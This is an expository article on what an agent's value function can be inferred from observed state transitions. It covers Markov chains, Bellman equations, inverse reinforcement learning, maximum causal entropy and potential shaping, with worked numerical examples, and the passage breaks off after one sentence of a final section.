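# Inferring an agent's value function from the transitions between its internal states

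## What is observed, and what is to be inferred

A system that processes information passes through a series of internal states. Examples are a vending machine's running count of the coins inside it and a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute while it produces text. An observer who can record these states can estimate transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows another. A value function gives each state a number for how good it is for the system to be there, taking into account what is likely to happen next. Economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have all worked on inferring such quantities from observed behaviour. The question here is how much of the value function can be inferred from the transition probabilities alone.

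Suppose an engineer finds a machine and does not know who built it or why. A panel shows which of a few internal states the machine is in, the reading changes once a second, and she can record it for as long as she likes. After a month she knows quite precisely how often each state follows each other state, and she notices that the machine keeps heading for one state in particular. That is not enough to conclude that the machine is trying to get there, since a marble in a bowl also keeps heading for the bottom, and hardly anyone thinks the marble wants to be there.

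### From a log to a transition matrix

The natural first model of such a log is a Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. We write u(j|i) for the probability that the machine goes from state i to state j. These probabilities form the transition matrix, a square table with one row for each current state, and each row sums to 1. We can estimate them just by counting. If the machine was in state A 400 times and went to state B on 100 of them, the estimate of u(B|A) is 1/4.

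Researchers have inferred discrete internal states from the activations of language models. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had three small language models answer questions step by step, reduced the activations at each step to 64 numbers, and grouped the steps into five clusters by similarity. They treated each cluster as a state and estimated the transition probabilities by dividing the number of transitions from one state to another by the total number out of the first. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded a model's activations at the end of each sentence of its reasoning and fitted a small number of hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activations change from one sentence to the next.

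A transition matrix can be fitted to a sequence that isn't Markov, so Harrasse and colleagues tested whether their sequences were. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for two steps ahead equal the one-step matrix multiplied by itself. In models with extra training for reasoning, the deviation from this equality was well below that of shuffled controls; in the base models the results were more scattered. Beating a shuffled sequence is a fairly low bar, so their other test is more informative. It compared the chain with one in which the next state depends on the previous two states instead of one, and in the large majority of runs on reasoning models the statistical criterion favoured the one-state version.

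In both studies, the states are partly the analysts' construction. Yu and colleagues chose five clusters, and seven would have given a different matrix. Merging two states that lead to different next states can even destroy the Markov property, because what happens next then depends on which of the two the machine was really in. Any value function derived from such a matrix therefore depends on how the analysts defined the states.

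### Decision processes and the Bellman equation

A Markov chain has no place in it for choice or purpose. The standard model that adds them is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, and three further ingredients:

- transition probabilities T(j|i,a), the chance of reaching state j after taking action a in state i;
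- a reward r, the immediate payoff of a state or of an action taken there;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so that with γ = 1/2 a reward two steps away counts for a quarter.

A policy π(a|i) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state i. The value V(i) of a state under that policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward. Since "from there onward" means the present reward plus whatever the next state is worth, value obeys a recursion. When the reward depends only on the state, it reads

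V(i) = r(i) + γ Σⱼ u(j|i) V(j),

where u(j|i) are the transition probabilities that result when the agent follows the policy. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the recursion picks out the best action:

V(i) = maxₐ [ r(i) + γ Σⱼ T(j|i,a) V(j) ].

Both go by the name of the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

A machine with two states shows how it works. State A has reward 0 and state B has reward 1. In A the machine can wait, which leaves it in A, or push, which takes it to B half the time. In B it has no choice: it stays with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls back to A. Let γ = 1/2. If the machine always pushes, then

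V(A) = 0 + ½ [½V(A) + ½V(B)]
V(B) = 1 + ½ [½V(A) + ½V(B)].

The two lines differ only by the reward, so V(B) = V(A) + 1. Substituting this into the first line gives V(A) = 1/2 and V(B) = 3/2. Pushing is also the best action, because waiting one step and then pushing is worth only half of V(A), or 1/4. A machine that pushed at only half of its opportunities would have lower values, 2/7 for A and 10/7 for B.

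In this direction, the equations for a fixed policy are a linear system with exactly one solution, as Rawat and Rust point out. Explanations of behaviour often run the same way, from value to transitions. Harrasse and colleagues found that reasoning training raised the probability of staying in the same state from 0.70 to 0.82 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but made no such difference in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They suggest, as one possible explanation for persistent states, that training which rewards a whole chain of reasoning makes staying in a state worth more than leaving it. The engineer has to go the other way, starting with transition probabilities such as 0.82 and inferring how much each state was worth to the agent.

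### Three things that go by the name of value

State A in the two-state machine has a reward of 0 and a value of 1/2. Reward and value also differ in chess. A program trained on a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw receives no reward until the game ends, but a middlegame position with an extra queen has a high value because it tends to lead to a win.

From here on, "value" without qualification means expected future reward. In everyday speech, a person's values are what the person cares about. If a chess player cares about winning, we expect her, for instance, to look for another route when the usual one is closed, or to turn down a bribe to throw the game. A value function has no such implications, because one exists for any policy, including that of a player who moves at random. That player has a definite expected result from every position but is not trying to win from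 any of them. So the fact that a value function fits a system is very little evidence about whether the system cares about anything.

### Inside the agent and outside it

In most work on decision processes, the states describe the agent's surroundings, such as the position on a board or a robot's place in the room. The engineer's log records the states of the machine itself. For a cleaning robot, the dirt on the floor is part of the environment, while the map in its memory and a flag meaning "return to dock" are internal states. The exact boundary is partly a convention. Textbooks usually count a robot's battery and motors as environment, because the decision-making part of the robot cannot change them at will.

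The robot's transition matrix depends on its surroundings as well as its program. Whether its flag flips from "clean" to "return to dock" depends partly on what its sensors pick up, so the measured probability is an average over the inputs the robot received during the measurement. Moving the same robot to a bigger house changes the matrix, even if its program stays the same. The sequence of internal states may also fail to be Markov when conditions in the world persist. A filthy room stays filthy for a while, so the robot's earlier states help to predict its next one even when its present state is known.

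It is also less clear what it means for a system to value one of its own states. A cleaning robot presumably values a "floor clean" flag because it indicates that the floor is clean. A robot that valued the flag itself could set it and stop cleaning. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the internal state stands for. Whether that state counts as a belief about the floor is a separate question.

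### What a log of states leaves out

A policy and an environment together produce a single chain:

u(j|i) = Σₐ π(a|i) T(j|i,a).

Each observed probability is an average of the effects of the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. If the two-state machine pushes on half of its opportunities, and a push works half the time, it goes from A to B with probability ½ × ½ = 1/4. The log shows only the 1/4, and three other machines would leave the same record. The first pushes at every opportunity, but its push works only one time in four, so it is doing everything it can to reach B. The second has a push that always works but uses it only one time in four, so it passes up B three times out of four. The third has no push at all, and its wiring sends it to B a quarter of the time, so the question of what it is trying to do may not even apply.

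Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves that observed state transitions do not, in general, determine how an agent chooses its actions or what those actions do. He illustrates the problem with a video of a television whose channel keeps changing, where the set may be broken or someone out of shot may have the remote control. The proof uses a case in which the next state is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The agent may be choosing with equal probability between an action that always leads to state 1 and one that always leads to state 2. Or it may be choosing with equal probability between an action that leads to state 1 three-quarters of the time and one that does so a quarter of the time. Both accounts give the same observed probabilities, and relabelling the actions does not turn one account into the other.

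Control engineers face the same obstacle when they study a process while its controller is running. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a simple feedback loop in which an engineer can measure a parameter of the process when the controller is disconnected, but cannot separate that parameter from the controller's setting when it is connected.

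If an observer can also see the agent's actions, and every combination of state and action keeps recurring, the observer can work out the transition probabilities for each action separately, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, normally starts from records of this kind. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem in terms of sequences of state–action pairs. The classical methods it describes also take the environment's transition probabilities as known, whereas the engineer with her panel has neither these probabilities nor a record of actions.

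An observer who sees only states could try to infer the missing actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action a lay behind a transition from i to j is proportional to T(j|i,a) π(a|i), where T gives the transition probabilities and π is the agent's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) infers hidden actions from successive states, but its method requires knowledge of T. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) adds that the answer also depends on π, so the inference is ill-defined in general unless one already has actions from that policy. The exception is a deterministic world in which every action from a state leads to a different next state, because the transition then identifies the action. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) does without actions and assigns costs directly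 to transitions between states. This is enough for imitation, because an imitator only has to have the same effect on the world as the original agent, but it does not help to decide whether a given transition was a choice.

Schur's solution is to watch several agents in the same environment. If the channel changes at different rates for different viewers, the viewers must be influencing the changes. He shows how to recover both the agents' policies and the effects of their actions, up to the naming of the actions, given a known number of actions and enough agents with sufficiently different policies. The proof assumes that the agents differ only in what they choose. That is a strong assumption for a log of internal states, because two machines with different policies will probably also differ in how their internal states update.

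### The three-state machine

The same small example will serve from here on. The engineer's machine has three internal states, and her log gives these transition probabilities:

| Now in | next in 1 | next in 2 | next in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| State 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The machine tends to move toward state 3. From state 1 it moves to state 2 twice as often as it stays put. From state 2 it moves to state 3 four times as often as to state 1, and in state 3 it stays put two times out of three. It never moves directly between states 1 and 3, but a machine that starts in state 1 has a 30 per cent chance of being in state 3 after two steps and a 43 per cent chance after three.

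The machine might be seeking state 3 somewhat unreliably, sliding there like the marble, or stuck there and struggling to get out, with one escape in three attempts as the best it can manage. The Bellman equation cannot show whether the machine values state 3, because it needs a reward to compute a value. With γ = 1/2 and a reward of 1 in state 3 only, the values of the three states are 0.19, 0.48 and 1.62, and the machine tends to move toward the best state. With the reward in state 1 instead, the same matrix gives 1.24, 0.10 and 0.02, and the machine tends to leave the best state. To dismiss the second reading, as most people would, the engineer has to assume that the machine is at least moderately good at getting what it values, and she did not find that in the log.

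## Inverse reinforcement learning and the soft Bellman equation

The simplest assumption about an agent's competence is that it is perfect. Rudolf Kalman started from this assumption in 1964, when he asked under what conditions an existing linear controller is optimal, meaning that it minimises some cost. Rawat and Rust trace the field of inverse optimal control to his paper, which dealt with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

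### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the problem for Markov decision processes in 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they characterise the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that reward depends only on the state, and let us name the actions so that the agent's choice in every state is a₁. The agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does, so a₁ is optimal if no other action leads to a better next state on average:

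Σⱼ T(j|i,a₁) V(j) ≥ Σⱼ T(j|i,a) V(j) for every state i and action a.

The values in this condition depend on the reward. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r, where r is the list of rewards, P₁ is the transition matrix under a₁ and I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also derives from Bellman optimality:

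(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

For the two-state machine from the previous section, the condition reduces to r(B) ≥ r(A). If the machine always pushes in state A, it has the same chances for its next state whether it is now in A or in B, so V(B) − V(A) = r(B) − r(A). Pushing is at least as good as waiting when V(B) ≥ V(A), which therefore requires r(B) ≥ r(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this, as do 0 and 100, or 0 and 0. When all rewards are zero, every policy is optimal, so zero reward is a solution for any behaviour, as Brown University (2024) notes in its lecture slides on the method.

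Ng and Russell wanted to pick out one reward from this set, and they chose the one that separates the agent's policy most sharply from its alternatives. For each state we take the gap between the chosen action and the best alternative, and add up the gaps. From the total we subtract a penalty λ times the size of the rewards, and we cap every reward at some maximum size R. Maximising this quantity is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. For the two-state machine the quantity is

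½[r(B) − r(A)] − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|).

The best answer is a reward of −R in state A and +R in state B if λ is below ½, and zero in both if λ is above ½. The machine's behaviour determines only which state has the higher reward, and the analyst's choice of λ and R determines the rest.

The condition also needs a matrix Pₐ for each alternative action, which the engineer does not have. Without alternative actions, the condition contains no inequalities, so every reward satisfies it.

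### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the true reward is often unnecessary. As an example, they wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(i) = w·φ(i), where φ might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's value is its expected discounted sum of rewards, so it equals w·μ, where μ is the policy's expected discounted count of each feature.

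In the three-state machine, if the features record only which state the machine is in, μ lists the discounted visits to each state. With γ = 1/2 and a start in state 1, these are 1.24, 0.57 and 0.19. For any rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the value of starting in state 1 is therefore 1.24r₁ + 0.57r₂ + 0.19r₃. Any other policy with the same discounted visits would have the same value, whatever the rewards are.

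An imitator that matches the expert's feature counts does as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, even if that reward remains unknown. If the two sets of counts are within ε of each other, and the reward's weights have length at most 1, the values differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts a list of policies with a random one and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the list and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. When that margin falls below ε, some mixture of the listed policies nearly matches the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a limited number of rounds. They tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 squares, where 30 per cent of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction.

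The method works even if the expert is not optimal. But the reward weights are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. This makes the algorithm less useful for learning what a driver cares about than for making a car drive like an expert.

### Choosing better actions more often

A perfectly optimal agent always takes the same action in a given state, unless several actions are equally good. People do not, and the engineer's machine may not either. If the observed agent takes two different actions in the same state, a model that assumes perfect optimality usually gives one of them zero probability, and then no reward can make the data likely. The standard remedy is to assume that the agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones.

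To state this precisely, we need the value of an action. Let Q(i,a) be the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state i and carries on with its policy afterwards:

Q(i,a) = r(i,a) + γ Σⱼ T(j|i,a) V(j).

Now suppose the agent picks probabilities π(a|i) for its actions to maximise the expected Q plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the choice, −Σₐ π(a|i) log π(a|i), multiplied by a weight τ, often called the temperature. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often.

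The maximum is easy to find. We set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, remembering that the probabilities must sum to 1. This gives Q(i,a) − τ log π(a|i) = c, where c is the same for all actions in state i. Therefore π(a|i) is proportional to exp(Q(i,a)/τ). Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 gives c = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(i,a)/τ). And since Q(i,a) − τ log π(a|i) equals c for every action, its average also equals c. That average is the expected Q plus the entropy bonus, which is the value of the state. We therefore have

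V(i) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(i,a)/τ)
π(a|i) = exp([Q(i,a) − V(i)]/τ).

Together with the definition of Q, these are the soft Bellman equations. The first replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoother function, which is never less than the maximum and exceeds it by at most τ times the log of the number of actions. The agent becomes perfectly optimal as τ shrinks to zero and approaches random choice as τ grows. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that there is exactly one solution for a given reward. Applying the equations once to any two guesses at Q shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the step leads every guess to the same solution.

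Suppose we now see the two-state machine push on 80 per cent of its opportunities in state A. Taking logs of the policy equation for both actions and subtracting, V(A) cancels:

τ [log π(push|A) − log π(wait|A)] = Q(A,push) − Q(A,wait).

The log of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, so with τ = 1 a push is worth 1.39 more than waiting. We learn only this difference between the two actions, because values of 1.39 and 0 would produce the same behaviour as 101.39 and 100.

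Getting from action values to state values also requires the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ. Pushing reaches B half the time and waiting never does, so the difference in Q is γ × ½ × [V(B) − V(A)]. If γ = 1/2, state B is worth 5.55 more than state A. If γ = 0.9, the difference is only 3.08, because an agent that gives the future more weight needs less incentive to push. Changing τ rescales all of these differences.

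An observer who sees only the states can infer the wrong sign for the difference in value between them. This machine goes from A to B on 40 per cent of its steps. If the observer assumes that a push always works, they will conclude that the machine pushes 40 per cent of the time and waits 60 per cent. The log of 0.4/0.6 is −0.41, so with γ = 1/2, state B would seem to be worth 0.81 less than state A. We could therefore infer that the machine prefers B or that it avoids B, depending on how well we think its push works.

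The soft model rules out some rewards that the perfect model allowed. If every state offers the same number of actions, an agent with zero reward chooses among them equally often, so a machine that pushes 80 per cent of the time does not have zero reward. But soft value includes the entropy bonus as well as expected reward, so a state can have a high value merely because the agent has many options there. A state with two equally good actions is worth 0.69τ more than it would be with only one.

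### Maximum entropy

The entropy bonus has a justification beyond making the equations convenient. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at it by asking how an observer should choose among the many distributions over paths that match an expert's feature counts. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the matching distribution that is otherwise as random as possible and so assumes no more than the data require. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a path with a reward of 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward of 2.

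When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 model multiplies this exponential by the probability of the outcomes that occurred. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the original argument for that step as heuristic and give a rigorous one. They prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the environment's own dynamics among those that match the feature counts. The same form appears in linearly solvable decision processes, discussed later. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the expected feature counts, which the original authors confirmed, and that computing the counts exactly improved the learned rewards.

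Even when computed exactly, the 2008 model treats chance outcomes as if the agent could influence them, so it can predict that the agent will prefer a gamble with a lower average reward. For example, a safe action might bring a reward of 1, while a gamble brings 3 or −3 on the toss of a fair coin. The safe path gets a weight of e¹, or about 2.7. The two gambling paths get ½e³ and ½e⁻³, which add up to about 10.1. The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 79 per cent of the time, although the gamble is worth 0 on average, and that the coin will come up in the agent's favour more than 99 times out of 100.

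Ziebart and colleagues removed this problem in 2010 by counting only the randomness of the agent's choices. Their *causal* entropy adds up −log π(a|i) along the path. In the example, the agent now compares the average rewards of 1 and 0 and gambles 27 per cent of the time. Maximising causal entropy while matching the expert's feature counts leads to the soft Bellman equations. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature, and each measures how much entropy is lost by matching that feature's count a little more closely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

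We can also get there by maximum likelihood, by looking for the reward weights that make the expert's recorded actions most probable. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that the two problems have the same solution when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which tells us how to change each weight to improve the fit, is remarkably simple:

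gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If the expert visits a state ten times in an average run and the model predicts seven visits, the reward for that state should go up. When the counts agree, the weights stop changing. The classical algorithm goes round this loop:

1. Guess the reward weights and solve the soft Bellman equations for the policy.
2. Follow that policy forward through the known dynamics to get its expected feature counts.
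3. Move the weights in the direction of the observed counts minus the expected ones, and repeat.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the 2008 version to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. Rawat and Rust report that it was nearly 80 per cent accurate on journeys not used in the fitting. The first step takes the most computation because it requires solving a full decision problem for every guess at the reward. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by improving the policy only once before each change to the weights, and they prove that the procedure still converges.

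### The same equations from unobserved tastes

Economists had the soft Bellman equations first. In the 1980s, John Rust was studying the replacement of bus engines and needed to explain why people in the same recorded situation made different decisions. In his model, the agent chooses optimally, but each action a has an extra payoff ε(a), called a taste shock, which changes from one occasion to the next. The agent sees the shocks and takes the action with the highest Q(i,a) + ε(a). The economist can't see them, so the choice looks random.

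For most distributions of the shocks, there is no simple formula for the choice probabilities. Rust used the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and Kang shows why it gives one. With shocks of unit scale, the probability that Q(i,a) + ε(a) is below x is exp(−exp(Q(i,a) − x)), leaving aside a constant that sets the average shock to zero. The highest value is below x only if all the values are, so we multiply these probabilities to get exp(−e⁻ˣ Σₐ exp(Q(i,a))). This is another Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σₐ exp(Q(i,a)), which is the soft value with τ = 1. The probability that a particular action is best is exp(Q(i,a)) divided by the same sum. These are the soft Bellman equations again, and Kang proves that the two models give the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions.

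Rust estimated such models by solving the decision problem anew for each guess at the reward. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a method that takes less computation. The economist first estimates the choice probabilities by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. In this model, the average shock attached to a chosen action is −τ log π(a|i), which is larger for rarer actions because the agent picks them only when their shocks are unusually favorable. The economist can therefore calculate the average unobserved part of the payoff from the observed frequencies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the economist then only has to solve a few linear systems once.

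Because of this equivalence, we cannot tell from any record of states and actions which of the two explanations is true. The first is that the agent likes to vary its behaviour, or that being precise takes effort. The second is that it always takes the best action, for reasons the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust, as economists, find the first hard to motivate, since it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also describe a third possibility, from the Bayesian method of Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007). In that method, the agent computes ordinary Q-values, as though it would act perfectly from now on, but then makes mistakes, with larger mistakes less likely than small ones. Its values contain no bonus for future randomness, so they do not satisfy the soft Bellman equations, though it chooses actions by the same exponential rule.

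The economists' explanation fits a log of internal states fairly naturally. Yu and colleagues grouped a language model's activations into five clusters, which discarded most of the information in them. Some of that information presumably helped to determine the next step, so transitions between clusters may look random only because it is missing. But Rust's model also assumes that the shocks are independent from one step to the next, given the state. Activations that carry information forward through a long computation would violate that assumption, and the inferred values would then be wrong even if the agent was optimal.

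### Larger problems and stronger assumptions

Later applications are much larger than the taxi-driver study. Rawat and Rust describe one for Google Maps that estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Neural networks now replace the table of values and the hand-written list of features, and several methods learn from recorded transitions without an explicit model of the environment.

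*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the whole procedure to classification and regression. A classifier learns the policy by predicting the agent's action from the state. Regression then solves a linear Bellman equation built from the log of that policy, and a formula gives the reward. To return a single reward, the method needs one extra piece of information for every state, such as the reward of a reference action like doing nothing. In simulated tests, it recovered the true reward better than an earlier neural method. Doing nothing has an obvious meaning for a customer who can decline to buy, but it is less clear what it would mean for a network between one internal state and the next.

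All of these advances keep the standard model's assumption that the agent plans with the true transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions assume this too, because they use what happened in place of what the agent expected. But a driver who sits in traffic every morning may like the route, or may wrongly expect it to be clear. Researchers can separate beliefs from rewards when they know one of them. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the players' reward was known, since winning a game counts as 1 and losing it as 0, so the researchers could infer the servers' beliefs about their chances. They attributed the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

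### Inference from states alone

Feature matching does not need recorded actions if the features describe only states. Abbeel and Ng's expert supplies only a sequence of states, and the maximum-entropy gradient needs only the observed state counts when the reward depends on the state alone. Zeng and colleagues describe a later method, f-IRL, which compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state and adjusts the reward until the two distributions agree. It works only for rewards that depend on the state alone.

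These methods still require knowing the effects of each action, or at least having a simulator in which a learner can try the actions. Without either, we cannot work out which states a different reward would have led to. A robotics engineer usually has such a simulator, but our engineer cannot test a different policy in her machine, so she has to make an assumption about the machine's options.

The most convenient one is that the machine chooses its next state directly. Each possible transition is then an action that always succeeds, and the observed u(j|i) is the policy itself. If the reward depends only on the present state, going from i to j is worth r(i) + γV(j), and the log-ratio of two transition probabilities gives a difference in value:

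τ log [u(j|i)/u(k|i)] = γ [V(j) − V(k)].

Applying this to the three-state machine with τ = 1 and γ = 1/2 gives inconsistent values. From state 1, the machine moves to state 2 twice as often as it stays, so V(2) − V(1) = 2 log 2, or 1.39. But from state 2, it stays four times as often as it returns to state 1, so V(2) − V(1) = 2 log 4, or 2.77. The values of states 2 and 3 are also inconsistent. From state 2, the machine is equally likely to stay or move to state 3, so V(3) = V(2). From state 3, it is twice as likely to stay as to return to state 2, so V(3) > V(2). Changing τ or γ can't remove these conflicts, because it rescales all the differences by the same factor.

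So this version of the model is false of the machine, whatever its rewards are. This result is useful because it shows that a table of transition probabilities can be enough to refute a soft Bellman model. The engineer might respond that some transitions are more likely than others even when the machine exerts no control, and that she should have allowed for this. She would then need to know how likely each transition is without control.

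She could instead keep the direct choice of next state and let the reward depend on the transition. Setting the reward of each action to the log of its observed probability then always gives a solution, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this solution as a starting point. For the three-state machine with τ = 1, staying in state 1 gets log 1/3, or −1.10, and moving to state 2 gets log 2/3, or −0.41. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 in every state, and the log of 1 is 0, so the soft Bellman equations hold with V = 0 everywhere. If the agent was soft-optimal for some other reward, the log probabilities still give the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. But they make state 3 worth no more than state 1, and they fit every possible transition matrix equally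 well, including one for a marble in a bowl.

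## Why many rewards and values fit the same behaviour

The log-probability reward makes every state of the three-state machine equally valuable, but the engineer's log gives her no reason to prefer that answer. Suppose she wants state 1 to have a value of 10, and states 2 and 3 to have a value of 0. With τ = 1 and γ = 1/2, she can assign a reward of 9.59 to moving from state 1 to state 2, 3.90 to staying in state 1, and −7.20 to returning from state 2 to state 1. The other transitions keep their log-probabilities as rewards. A machine with these rewards still leaves state 1, its most valuable state, two times out of three, exactly as in her log, because the reward for leaving is so high.

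### Any value function will do

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that this always works. Take an agent that obeys the soft Bellman equations and gives every action some positive probability. Suppose we know its policy π, its discount factor γ, its temperature τ and the effects of all its actions. Then for any function V whatever, there is exactly one reward that makes V the agent's value function and reproduces its policy:

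r(i,a) = τ log π(a|i) + V(i) − γ Σⱼ T(j|i,a) V(j).

The proof is short. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the last term cancels and Q(i,a) = τ log π(a|i) + V(i). Putting this into the soft formula for the value of a state gives

τ log Σₐ exp(Q(i,a)/τ) = τ log [exp(V(i)/τ) Σₐ π(a|i)] = V(i),

since the probabilities sum to 1. The soft policy, exp([Q(i,a) − V(i)]/τ), comes out as π(a|i). Both equations hold, and they have only one solution for a given reward, so V is the value function and π is the policy. No other reward gives this V and this π, because the formula is just the policy equation solved for r.

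We can reach the same conclusion by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, and these are the n values V(i).

So however long we watch the agent, and however well we know the environment, we learn nothing about V unless we restrict the reward in some way. An agent chooses by the sum of immediate reward and future value, and its choices do not show how much of the sum comes from each. Someone who goes to the gym every day may enjoy exercise, or may hate it and want to be healthy. One explanation may be more plausible than the other, but the theorem implies that we need evidence other than her attendance to choose between them.

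### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described the same freedom in 1999, when they asked how a designer could add hints to a reward without changing the optimal behaviour. Pick any function h of the state, called a potential, and add γh(j) − h(i) to the reward for moving from i to j. Along a path through states i₀, i₁, i₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γh(i₁) − h(i₀)] + γ[γh(i₂) − h(i₁)] + γ²[γh(i₃) − h(i₂)] + … = −h(i₀),

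because everything after the first h(i₀) cancels. Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking stays the same. This is potential shaping. It changes the value function from V to V − h, and we can choose h to make the result anything we like.

For a soft-optimal agent with known τ, γ and transitions, shaping is the only ambiguity. A perfectly optimal agent leaves others, as in the two-state machine. If two rewards with value functions V₁ and V₂ give the same soft-optimal policy, subtracting one reward formula from the other leaves exactly a shaping term, with h = V₂ − V₁. Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for the economists' model in 2002. Rawat and Rust trace the negative half, that choices alone do not determine rewards, to Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994.

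### The broken switch

Whether any of this matters depends on what we want to predict. Consider an agent with two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" leaves it where it is, and "switch" takes it to the other state. Its reward is always zero, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, so it chooses each action half the time. Now let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 2, and attach the expected shaping term to each action, r_h = γE[h(next state)] − h(present state):

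| | reward for staying | reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 1.8 |
| State B | −0.2 | −2 |

An agent with these rewards gains reward by pressing the switch in A and then loses reward by being in B. The two effects cancel exactly, so it also chooses each action half the time. Its values are 6.93 in A and 4.93 in B, whereas the indifferent agent's value is 6.93 in both.

Suppose the switch in A stops working, so that pressing it leaves the agent in A, and the agent knows this. Both actions in A now lead to the same future, so only their immediate rewards matter. The indifferent agent still presses the switch half the time. The agent with the shaped reward presses it with probability e^1.8/(1 + e^1.8), or 86 per cent, because it now gets the 1.8 without going to B. When it is in B, it leaves 83 per cent of the time to get back to the broken switch. We could not have told these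 agents apart using data from before the switch broke, however much we had.

Other predictions are the same whichever compatible reward we use. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that all the rewards compatible with a policy give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. These rewards also give the same prediction of what the agent would do if we removed an action. If we remove the switch from state A, the agent in B will stay there 84 per cent of the time under both of our rewards. (It would have no choice of action in A, and the entropy bonus makes choice valuable.) The shaping terms still cancel because removing an action leaves the effects of the others unchanged, whereas breaking the switch changes the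 effect of an action that the agent can still take.

The wrong prediction also depends on giving the agent the 1.8 for pressing the switch. If the agent received it for arriving in B instead, it would get nothing when the switch was broken, and the shaped reward would also predict 50 per cent. Ng, Harada and Russell made their shaping term depend on the actual next state, which is why their result holds whatever the transitions are. But we can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether a reward belongs to an action or to its outcome. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we can always replace a reward for outcomes with its average for each action, but that the two are equivalent only for one particular set of transition probabilities.

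### A second setting

If we can break the switch and watch what happens, we can also tell which agent we have by whether the rate is 50 or 86 per cent.

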